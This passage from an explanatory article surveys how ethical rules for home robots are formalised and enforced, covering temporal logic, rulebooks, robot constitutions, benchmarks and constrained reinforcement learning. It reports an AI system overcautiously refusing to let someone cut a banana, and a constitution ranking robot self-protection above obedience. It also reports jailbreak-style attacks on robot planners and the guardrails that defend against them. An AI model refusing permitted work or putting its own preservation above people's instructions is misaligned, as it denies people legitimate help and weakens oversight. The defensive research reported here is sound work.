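SLEEC rules suit events and responses, but a condition that must hold throughout a movement is easier to write in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G p means p holds at every moment from now on, and F p means p holds now or at some later moment. The formula p U q means p holds until q becomes true, and q eventually becomes true.

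A first attempt at rule 3 is G (hot → ¬above): at every moment, if the liquid is hot, the mug is not above a person. Both words need a measurement. Suppose the household counts anything over 50 °C as hot. Let d be the horizontal distance, seen from the ceiling, between the mug and the nearest part of anyone's body. The mug is above a person when d is zero, but tea can splash sideways and a child can move, so the engineer requires a clearance of 0.4 metres:

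G (T > 50 → d ≥ 0.4)

This formula makes it impossible to hand over the tea, because the mug has to come closer than 0.4 metres to the adult who asked for it. The engineer can fix this by writing a separate condition for each person:

G (T > 50 → d_child ≥ 0.4)

(T > 50 → d_adult ≥ 0.4) W reach

The symbol W stands for "weak until". The robot must keep its clearance from the adult until they reach for the mug, or indefinitely if they never do. With the ordinary until, U, the robot would violate the rule if the adult fell asleep and never reached for the mug. Another condition, d_adult > 0, still applies during the handover, so the robot offers the mug beside the armrest, not over the adult's lap.

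Rule 4 depends on the past, so it needs the symbol S, for "since":

G (touch → (¬withdraw S agree))

Whenever the robot is touching the adult, the adult must have agreed earlier and not withdrawn since. This is slightly too strict, because the robot cannot let go instantly and so breaks the rule the moment the adult pulls away. A workable version would allow perhaps half a second for letting go. The robot also needs a separate copy of the formula for each person and each kind of touch.

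A formula of this kind is either true or false. Robustness measures the margin by which the robot keeps or breaks the rule. Suppose the robot carries the mug past the child and measures distances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.45 metres. With a minimum of 0.4 metres, the margins are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin, here 0.05 metres. If the last distance had been 0.35 metres, the robustness would have been −0.05, meaning that the robot broke the rule by five centimetres.

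A planner can use this number to compare paths that all satisfy the rule. In this case, the rule gave little protection, because a running child covers five centimetres in about 25 milliseconds. Bricher and Müller found a depth error of about 0.21 metres, so a measured distance of 0.45 metres could mean a real one of 0.24, and the robot could not tell whether it had kept the rule. To allow for the error, it would have to keep a measured distance of at least 0.61 metres.

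Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a path that comes within 0.45 metres of the child once scores the same as one that stays at that distance for the whole walk. If distance is measured at intervals, the score can also miss a closer approach between measurements. Rules that combine different quantities can produce misleading scores. The robustness of "if T > 50, then d ≥ 0.4" is the larger of 50 − T and d − 0.4, which compares degrees with metres. Tea at 45 °C would score 5 however close it came to the child. That looks a hundred times safer than the 0.05 scored by hotter tea kept 0.45 metres away, but the two scores are in different units. Engineers have to rescale the quantities first, and the scale they choose affects which path the planner chooses.

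Consent has no natural margin. A speech recogniser may output 90% confidence that a person said "yes", but that number measures the robot's uncertainty about the word, not how willing the person was.

### China's proposed ethics standard as a test

A recent Chinese proposal shows how far an official text can go towards rules a machine can check. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua). The ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December, and none of the proposed demands is in force. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, counts nine planned standards for humanoids, including this one. The others cover matters such as mechanical and electrical safety.

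Some of the demands are close to being formulas already, while others depend on words that no sensor can measure.

| Proposed demand | Possible check | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on | G (on → notice showing) | Yes, once the standard defines the notice |
| Get the user's active confirmation before intimate contact | G (intimate touch → confirmed) | Yes, once someone lists which contact is intimate |
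| Turn off the emotional mode with one press | G (press → mode off within one second) | Yes, if the mode is a separate function |
| Delete stored data within a time limit | G (stored → deleted by the deadline) | Yes, from the robot's records |
| Carry a unique code that nobody can alter | Inspection before sale | Yes, but not by monitoring behaviour |
| Limit "excessive" emotional companionship | None as worded | No |
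| Never induce emotional dependence | None as worded | No |

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to check, although a notice that works for one user may not work for another. A light on the robot's chest is no use to a blind person, and a spoken reminder every minute would be too intrusive.

The requirement about intimate contact closely resembles rule 4, and the word "active" means that silence no longer counts as agreement, as it did in the SLEEC version. But the requirement covers less than the household's rule, which applies to every touch. A hand on the shoulder, for example, may not count as intimate under the standard.

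The emotional off switch requires a robot to have an emotional mode that can be turned off. A manufacturer can disable a separate module for facial expressions or affectionate phrases. But if the warmth comes from how a language model learned to talk, there is no clearly separate part to disable, and testing that the button works would prove little about the conversation that follows.

Measuring "excessive" companionship requires first deciding how much is too much. A regulator could set a proxy that is easy to check, such as a limit of two hours of conversation a day, but it might cut off a housebound person who benefits from talking while allowing an hour of skilful manipulation. Dependence is harder to check because it develops over months. The proposal forbids the robot from inducing dependence, so an investigator would have to show that the robot caused it. A log of conversations could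 provide evidence, but a check on the robot's next action cannot show what caused the dependence.

The choice of proxy also has commercial consequences. Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. UBTech sells a line of lifelike humanoids for what it calls "emotional companionship", and *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), in China Daily, reported more than 13,000 pre-orders for the line within about a week of its launch. Such a company knows a lot about how people use these robots and has a strong interest in what counts as "excessive".

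China's science ministry had issued broader guidelines for robot research on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry prominent markers that identify them as robots, and people must be able to suspend, adjust or terminate their operation. Engineers can test both requirements. The guidelines also call for "human primacy" and for preventing emotional manipulation of children, older people and people with disabilities. A SLEEC group could start from these principles, but each would need a proxy before a robot could follow it.

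### When the robot cannot keep every rule

The exception "unless personFalling" in the consent rule above settles the moral question of whether the robot may grab a falling person who has not consented.

There is no time to ask a falling person for permission, and most people would presumably say yes. But someone with brittle bones may have told the robot never to grab them, and that refusal should outweigh presumed consent. The exception could apply only to people who have not refused a catch in advance. False alarms also matter, because a robot that reacts to every quick downward movement will sometimes grab an adult who is only bending over.

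Catching someone also conflicts with rule 1. Holding up a 70 kg adult takes about 690 N, roughly five times the 140 N limit for sustained force on the chest. Even a partial catch could hurt the person, although it may hurt less than hitting the floor.

A SLEEC rule with an "unless" clause is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception overrides it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls these clauses "hedge clauses" and explains that they give principles such as autonomy and privacy more or less weight depending on the context.

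Temporal logic also gives no guidance once the robot has broken an "always" rule, because the formula then stays false whatever the robot does next. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, can express duties that arise from a breach. For example, the robot ought not to touch anyone without consent, but if it has done so, it ought to let go and explain why.

Exceptions are still all or nothing. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more graded approach for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives a plan a score for how badly the plan violates it, with zero for full compliance. The score for speeding, for instance, can be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. A rulebook does not forbid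 any plan outright, because the vehicle has to choose one even when every option is bad.

Suppose the adult stands up to take the tea and stumbles while the robot is holding the mug in one hand. If the adult weighs 70 kg and their centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 70 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 480 joules. The other scores here are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Impact on the adult | Hot mug above the adult | Touch without consent |
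|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 480 J | 0 s | 0 s |
| Catch at once with the free hand | 60 J | 0.8 s | 3 s |
| Set the mug aside, then catch | 150 J | 0 s | 3 s |

If impact has the highest priority, the robot catches the adult at once, because that action has the lowest number in the impact column, 60, and the planner uses the other columns only to break ties. If hot liquid comes first, standing still and setting the mug aside tie at zero, and impact breaks the tie in favour of setting the mug aside. If consent comes first, the robot stands still and the adult falls to the floor.

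A strict order can give odd results. If impact is ranked first, the robot would choose a plan that reduces impact by one joule over a plan that keeps hot tea away from the adult's face. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined into one score, so the robot can trade one against another. If each second under the mug counts as 200 joules, standing still scores 480, catching at once scores 60 + 160 = 220, and setting the mug aside scores 150, so the robot sets the mug aside. With any weight below about 113 joules per second, it would catch the adult at once, so whoever sets the weight has to justify it.

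A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. Suppose impact and hot liquid both outrank consent, but neither outranks the other. Setting the mug aside is then better than standing still, because it reduces the impact and does worse only on consent, which ranks lower. Catching at once is neither better nor worse than setting the mug aside, so the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider it an advantage that rule writers need to settle only the priorities they care about.

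One of their experiments shows how much the order matters. They gave the planner false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane, even though the impact would be faster. A home robot with a similar priority might let the adult fall, because it would be at fault for a clumsy catch but not for the fall. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities about safety and liability should come from public debate and regulation rather than from engineers.

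The approach also has to handle many rules. NuTonomy's cars used about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They prove that adding a rule at the bottom of the order never reverses an earlier preference. A household could therefore add "use the blue mug on Sundays" without weakening the rule about hot liquid. A rule added higher up could reverse earlier preferences, so the manufacturer would have to check the whole order again.

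### Winfield's rescue experiment

Priorities cannot help when two people are in equal danger. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this case with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One of them, the rescuer, had to cross a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena that contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks played the part of people, and could steer around obstacles but not detect the hole.

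Every half second, a simulator predicted the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by the rescuer. If every move left the "people" equally safe, the rescuer chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the move that left them in the least danger, even at some risk to itself. Winfield and colleagues noticed the resemblance to Asimov's first law.

When one "person" headed for the hole, the rescuer cut across its path and turned it away in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "person" at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of them 19 times (about 58%), including 3 runs (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes one of these failures as "dithering".

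The simulator gave neither "person" priority, and the controller had no memory of its previous choice, so the rescuer could keep trying to help both until it was too late for either. It succeeded largely by chance, when small differences in starting position and timing made one "person" appear in danger first and the rescuer went to that one.

The same thing could happen in the living room if the adult stumbles just as the child slips on spilled tea. A rulebook that ranks the two harms equally needs a way to break ties and to keep the robot from switching back and forth, such as a small penalty for changing plans. The home robot would also have a harder task than the e-puck, which got exact positions from a motion-tracking system and ran its simulations on a laptop.

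Robots that can simulate the consequences of their actions still need written rules. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that an ethics based on consequences is easier to build than one based on duties, because a simulator can estimate consequences. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) present internal simulation as an alternative to checking logical statements. But someone still has to decide which consequences count and whose safety comes first. A simulator that predicts injuries can also miss violations of consent. For example, a robot that gently strokes a sleeping adult's arm breaks rule 4 without causing any injury.

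### Whether norms are too varied to formalise

Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's 1950 objection that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. Norms also differ between cultures, which makes the rules harder to write. *NormAd* (2024) tests how well language models adapt to different cultures, using stories about behaviour that is appropriate in one country but inappropriate in others.

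Personal distance varies in the same way. The anthropologist Edward Hall proposed in 1966 that intimate distance ends at about 0.45 metres and personal distance at about 1.2 metres, but he based these figures mainly on middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States. A robot that applied them everywhere would seem cold to some people and intrusive to others. Even within one home, a child may want to climb on the robot while a visiting grandparent wants it on the other side of the room.

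Defenders of formal rules can reply that rules need not be rigid, because engineers can add exceptions as they discover them and use the tools to check each one for conflicts with the rest. This works well for a narrow task such as carrying tea, where people can list most of the relevant situations. It works less well for a robot that does everything in a home, because each exception must depend on something the robot can sense, and the list has no natural end. Calinescu and colleagues accept that developers still lack a formal way to decide when a set of rules is sufficient.

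Some of the difficulty comes from vague words, which have no sharp boundary in any culture. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) represents SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A robot half a metre away might be "too close" to a degree of 0.7, and the controller could slow it down or back it away accordingly. This keeps the robot's behaviour from changing abruptly at an arbitrary distance, but someone has to choose how quickly the degree rises as the robot approaches, and that choice may also differ between cultures.

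Another reply is that robots can learn norms from the people around them. Censi and colleagues suggest learning details such as how much clearance to leave around an obstacle from local driving data, while fixed safety rules keep the highest priority. Then even malicious data could not teach the car to ignore the safety rules. In the home, the robot could learn which side of the chair the adult prefers for the mug, while the 0.4-metre distance from the child stays fixed.

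Learning is a riskier basis for consent. People put up with touches they dislike, especially from a machine they depend on. A robot that treats a lack of protest as approval could therefore learn that it may touch people who don't want to be touched. The household should require an explicit "yes" for touch, and let the robot learn only preferences where a mistake would do little harm.

The objection is strongest against a complete code of conduct and much weaker against a rule such as keeping hot tea away from a child, which hardly varies between cultures. Developers can leave norms that nobody can list or measure in advance in ordinary language and have a model interpret them.

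## Giving the robot its rules in ordinary language

A rule in ordinary language affects what a robot does only through a model that reads it. Developers can put the rule in the planner's prompt, or give it to a separate model that judges each plan before the robot acts. They can also have a model label examples as keeping or breaking the rule, and then train on those labels. Constitutional AI, a training method for chatbots, uses this last approach. A language model criticises answers against a list of written principles, and, as Sermanet and colleagues explain, its judgements replace human ratings.

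If a rule was used to label training data, changing it means retraining the model, but the trained model doesn't need the rule as input. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) likewise separates explicit rule systems from constraints that a model learns during training.

In *Refusals That Bend* (2026), the planner for a one-armed mobile robot receives 63 numbered rules in its prompt with every query. One reads "I should always prioritize safety when interacting with humans and flammable materials." The rule is easy to understand, but it gives no distance or temperature, so the planner has to work out what it requires in a particular room.

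### AutoRT's constitution and the protections beside it

Robot constitutions were first tried on a large scale in offices. Google DeepMind wanted training data from ordinary buildings and had more robots than people to watch them. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran for seven months in four buildings, with over 20 robots working at once at its peak, and recorded 77,000 attempts at tasks. Each person supervised three to five mobile robots. A vision-language model described the view from each robot's camera, and a language model proposed tasks. A language model given a second prompt then matched each task with a way of carrying it out or rejected it.

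Both prompts contained the constitution, which began with a modified version of Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause against allowing humans to come to harm through inaction, partly because the robots could do so little to prevent harm. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Further rules banned tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and tasks that required two arms or lifting anything heavier than a book.

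Under these rules, a robot could not serve tea, because the task involves a person. Such blunt bans suited data collection, where a robot that skips one task can try another, but they are poorly suited to a home.

The language model proposed 259 tasks across 64 scenes, and the researchers judged 228 (88%) of them acceptable. The filter removed 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, along with 28 acceptable ones, leaving 214 tasks, of which 200 (93%) were acceptable. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed all came up when a human operator was due to steer the robot, and the operators refused them.

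The constitution's effect is clearer in harder scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Adding it to the prompt raised the number of safe task proposals from 9 of 50 to 35 of 50. When the researchers deliberately prompted for unsafe tasks, a filter with the constitution caught 34 of 36, while a filter without it caught 4.

Ahn and colleagues did not rely on the text alone, since a model may not follow its prompt. The robots paused if the force on a joint exceeded a threshold, and a physical button stopped them at once; neither safeguard depended on a language model. At least one person had to keep every robot in sight unless barriers enclosed the workspace. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand.

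### Test cases from scenes and hospital reports

People who write a constitution by hand cover only the dangers they think of. AutoRT also needed its own hand-labelled tasks to test how well its constitution worked. Sermanet and colleagues addressed both problems by building a set of test questions, the ASIMOV benchmark, and generating rules from the same material.

The image questions start from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing head-mounted cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2024, suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then writes several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral or undesirable instructions for each. Whether an instruction is desirable can depend on the context. For example, picking up a chainsaw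 to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.

Other questions come from the US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which gathers reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. In a typical entry, a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron. Sermanet and colleagues used 338,265 cases from 2023. Gemini turned them into scenarios told by the injured person or someone nearby, such as a parent, and added actions that would raise or lower the risk. It then made the questions harder by adding a detail that reversed the right answer. For example, a report of a scald might become a question about passing a mug of tea to someone with a child on their lap, with the added detail that the tea has gone cold.

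Sermanet and colleagues compared constitutions on a validation set that contains 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. People voted on whether each instruction was undesirable. The training set contains about 2.9 million instructions and no human labels.

### From single rules to a constitution

For each risky picture, Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the harm. For one picture, it wrote "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Thousands of such rules overlap and sometimes conflict, so Sermanet and colleagues tried several ways of condensing them. They picked rules at random, had a model summarise them by theme, or merged them one at a time. Merging worked best. It adds a rule only if the list does not already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.

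Generated rules still need a human editor. One prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would confine a home robot to one room. Another required consent before any action, which goes far beyond the household's rule 4. A robot that followed it literally would ask permission to pick up the mug, turn round or walk.

A language model can also automatically amend rules that are too broad or too narrow. It generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then adds an exception or rewords the rule to cover it. It repeats this until it finds no further problem. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, because a cut is an injury. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

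Rule 3, on hot liquid, shows how this works and where it can go wrong. Suppose the household first writes:

1. "Never carry hot liquid near a person."

The adult in the armchair is a person, so the robot can never serve the tea. An amendment adds an exception:

2. "Never carry hot liquid near a person, unless someone has asked for a drink."

Now the adult's request lifts the ban for the whole room, and the robot may carry the mug over the child on its way to the armchair. A second amendment ties the exception to the person being served:

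3. "Bring hot liquid near a person only to serve an adult who asked for it. Keep it away from everyone else, and never pass it above anyone. If you cannot do this, stop and wait."

| Situation | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult asks for tea and the child is in another room | Refuses | Serves | Serves |
| The adult asks for tea and the child is sitting on the direct route | Refuses | May carry the mug over the child | Goes round or waits |
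| The child climbs onto the adult's lap before the handover | Refuses | May hand over the mug above the child | Waits |

The third wording handles all three situations, but a model could easily generate a fourth. If the robot is waiting in the middle of the room with a hot mug and the child runs towards it, standing still may be wrong. Amendment stops when the model can't produce another objection, which happens sooner with a weaker model. Keeping the old situations and checking every new wording against them also helps, because an exception that solves one problem can create another.

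The rule has grown from 7 words to 35. In the benchmark, ten rounds of amendment expanded a list of 32 generated rules from about 3,000 characters to about 67,000.

### What the 84.3% measures

Sermanet and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare 339 constitutions. They gave the model a situation, an instruction and a constitution, and it classified the instruction as violating the constitution or not. The alignment rate is the share of classifications that matched the human labels, so guessing would score about 50%.

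Each constitution was tested in two modes. In normal mode, the model applied its usual standards of right and wrong. In adversary mode, it was prompted to swap good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. The top score of 84.3% is the average of the two modes.

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
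| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine principles written by Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five amendments | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Nearly all of the safety gain, from 58.6% to 84.3%, comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the best-scoring list gains only four points over no constitution, and the three words "Do no harm" reach 86.3%, so most of the relevant common sense was already in Gemini.

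The model with no constitution also had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, and a model told to swap good and bad will almost inevitably get that wrong. The models with a constitution had to judge whether the instruction broke a written rule, which is closer to a question of fact. The average is therefore best read as a measure of how much guidance the text itself contains, which matters if the model reading it is unreliable, or is small and fast with little knowledge of hazards. It is weaker evidence of how much the text helps a capable model that is working normally.

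Generated rules did not always beat human ones. Without amendment, the 32 generated rules scored below Asimov's laws, even in normal mode. Amendment made the generated list much better but Asimov's laws worse. On the hospital questions, six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, even though those rules came entirely from pictures. This part of the benchmark has only 163 human labels, so the gain is about eight answers. Asimov's laws scored 87.6% there with Gemini and 92.0% with GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests the choice of model matters about as much as the choice of rules.

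The winning constitution is also impractical. At nearly 300,000 characters, it is as long as a short novel, so it is slow for a model to process and hard for a parent to check. A list of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters reached 82.3%, a much better trade-off between length and score. The winner's score is probably a little too high, because it was the highest of 339 scores on the same questions.

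These figures measure how well the model answered questions about instructions. No robot moved during the test, so they don't show how often a robot would behave safely. The score also treats a needless refusal and a missed danger as equal errors, which households would not.

### Making vague rules concrete before the robot acts

A model that answers only "violation" or "no violation" doesn't show its reasoning. In some newer systems, the model instead translates the rules into precise conditions for the room the robot is in, and ordinary software checks them.

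Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, call their version RoboGuard. A designer gives it a few general rules, in their tests to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. It also receives a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of the objects and places the robot has found. A language model reasons through each rule and writes temporal logic formulas that mention those actions and places. If the child is sitting on the rug, a formula for the tea might be:

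G (carryingHot → ¬goto(rug))

RoboGuard then turns the planner's proposal into a sequence of actions and checks it step by step against the formulas. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formulas. The language model that writes the formulas does not receive the user's request, so a hostile user cannot directly prompt it to drop a rule.

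In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues gave a planner hostile instructions meant to make it produce harmful plans. These attacks succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it, and the protected robot still completed every harmless task. Attackers with full access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. Removing the written reasoning raised the failure rate in one set of tests from 4.3% to 12.8%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks.

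Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but not that the formulas express what the designer meant. The remaining failures came from this gap, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The map also has to be right. In one test, RoboGuard generated no rule about collisions until the robot had found a person, so it would also generate none for a child hidden behind the armchair.

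A later system from largely the same group works from camera images instead of a finished map (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*). A vision-language model receives only a general guideline, such as following pedestrian social norms, and names safe and unsafe regions in the scene, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Other software finds those regions in the image and marks them on a floor map, and a safety filter keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones.

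This system, CORE, behaved correctly in 95% of 60 simulated runs. A version whose rules a language model had written beforehand, without seeing the place, did so in 55%. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of runs. The failures happened because the model missed or misjudged a hazard, or because the software put the hazard in the wrong place; none came from the filter. Each reading of the scene took about four seconds, so CORE can keep a robot away from a wet floor but could not keep hot tea away from a child running at 2 metres per second, who would cover 8 metres in that time.

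Most rules in a long list do not apply at any given moment. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep their rules in a readable library, which they call a constraint space, and train a small network to select the ones that matter for the current task and scene. A plain text search would retrieve the rule about hot liquid and children whenever someone mentions tea, even if no child is at home.

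On 150 new tasks with a library of 93 rules, the network found 37.5% of the rules that applied, compared with 24.3% for a search by similarity of meaning. It chose exactly the right set for 4 of the tasks. A planner that was given only the selected rules would therefore miss most of the relevant ones.

Wu and colleagues add a second model, the Safety Inspector, to catch what the first step misses. It checks each plan and, if it is unsafe, sends a corrected set of rules back to the planner. After three failed attempts, the robot asks a person for help. Depending on the underlying model, the inspector made the right pass-or-fail decision in 90 to 98% of test cases, but its full correction matched the expected one in only 35 to 67% of the unsafe plans it caught. In a demonstration on a real robot, the extra rules led the planner to have the robot move scissors out of the way before reaching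 for a roll of tape.

Once another model approves the corrections, the system also uses them as labels to retrain the rule selector and the inspector, and adds any new rules to the library. In five successive groups of 10 scenes, people judged 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes both safe and complete. Those numbers are too small and uneven to show steady improvement. The approval step also calls for some caution in a home, because a model that can add rules without asking anyone could leave the household subject to rules it has never read.

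### Readable rules and the layer that moves the arm

The best argument for written rules is that people can find and correct a mistake. In a live test by Sermanet and colleagues, a model unreasonably refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Its output cited the rule it had applied, so an editor would know which line to change. If a trained policy kept stopping short of the banana, an editor would have no cited rule to check. Written rules also let parents, regulators and manufacturers argue over the same text, and a manufacturer can give that text to several models.

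The main objection is that a written rule has no effect until a model interprets it, and two models may interpret it differently. In the banana example, one planner might interpret "Keep it away from everyone else" as 20 centimetres and another as 2 metres. Better models will probably make fewer foolish mistakes, but the wording still won't specify a distance.

A more serious problem is that the constitution may have no effect on the movement layer. A judge that approves the instruction "hand over the mug" has not checked the path that the VLA then chooses. Wu and colleagues state that their system does not replace collision avoidance or motion-level safety control. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) addresses the same weakness, that VLAs for legged robots interpret commands well but lack explicit safety assurance. It adds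 a separate layer that maps the surroundings in three dimensions and plans paths around obstacles, and tests it on humanoid and four-legged robots. That layer prevents collisions, but it could not account for a mug being hot unless another component supplied that information.

The objection shows that a constitution is not enough to make a robot safe. A constitution is still useful because some rules depend on things a distance sensor can't detect, such as who asked for the tea or whether a "yes" meant consent. For rule 3, the planner can read the rule, recognise the hot mug and decide to wait while the child is in the way. A faster component then needs the label "hot", the positions of both people and the 0.4-metre clearance as a number. If a parent later edits the sentence to ask for a wider margin, somebody must also change that number, or the robot will accept the new rule but keep moving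 with the old clearance.

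## Training a policy to respect constraints

Engineers can also train the movement layer's policy to keep the 0.4-metre clearance. The simplest method is a soft constraint, with a penalty in the reward for coming closer, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose.

Suppose training can produce two policies. Policy A carries the tea straight across the room, earns 10 points per delivery and violates the clearance 0.5 times on average. Policy B goes round the child, earns 8 points and violates it 0.1 times. With a penalty of 3 per violation, A scores 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and B scores 8 − 0.3 = 7.7, so training selects A. B scores higher only if the penalty is above 5, because it earns 2 fewer points and avoids 0.4 violations per delivery, and 2 / 0.4 = 5.

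Engineers cannot work out that threshold beforehand, because it depends on policies that training has not yet produced. It also depends on the rest of the reward. If they later double the points for each delivery, the threshold rises to 10, and a penalty of 6, which used to favour B, now favours A. A very high penalty can make inaction score best. At 100 per violation, B scores −2, while a robot that never leaves the kitchen scores 0.

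### Setting a budget instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the penalty with a budget for violations. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

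Here π is the policy, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over many episodes. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Eitan Altman set out this framework in a 1999 book. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, an early way of training neural networks under such budgets, which enforces the constraints within each small update of the policy. A simpler and now common approach combines reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

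J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty whose size changes during training. After each batch of episodes, the software compares the measured cost with the budget and updates the multiplier, with α setting the size of the step:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

If the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises and violations weigh more in the next update. If the policy stays below its budget, λ falls, though never below zero.

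Suppose training chooses between the same two policies with a budget of 0.1, α = 1 and λ starting at 0. It first selects A, which exceeds the budget by 0.4, so λ rises by 0.4 per round. After 12 rounds λ is 4.8 and A still scores higher. After 13 rounds λ is 5.2, and B scores 8 to A's 7.92. B's cost equals the budget, so λ stops changing. Nobody had to guess the threshold of 5, and if the points for a delivery doubled, λ would just rise further. The household can also discuss a budget of one violation in ten deliveries more easily than a penalty of 5.2 points.

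If the budget is 0.3, A exceeds it and B stays below it, so λ hovers around 5 and training keeps switching between the two. A robot that used the riskier policy, A, for half its deliveries and B for the rest would still satisfy the constraint, because it would average exactly 0.3 violations.

### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied Lagrangian training to a VLA that controls a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to find an object in an unfamiliar house, pick up an object in front of it, or do both to fetch an object.

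A policy cannot learn to avoid dangers that never occur in training, so the team first made dangers common. They used 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 3D objects, and defined five kinds of violation:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but that has since left its view.
- **Fragile collections:** it disturbs nearby fragile objects while handling another.
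- **Critical points:** it upsets something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table. To find such objects, the software gives everything in the scene a tiny push and records what moves.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous, such as a lit stove.

Each violation adds a cost of 1, and a step without one has a cost of 0. When a violation unfolds over several steps, only the last step receives the cost. Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost at the end of its training. FLaRe is an existing method that trains only for task success.

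The starting policy was SPOC, a VLA trained purely by imitation. The baselines were SPOC itself, FLaRe, and a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Reward for the task (FLaRe) | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
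| FLaRe with a penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Lagrangian (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Compared with FLaRe, total cost across the three tasks fell by about 84%, and success rose slightly in each task. The version with a fixed penalty lowered success in two tasks and did not reduce violations in the third. In a separate test of several fixed penalties, none that met the budget matched the success rate of the changing λ.

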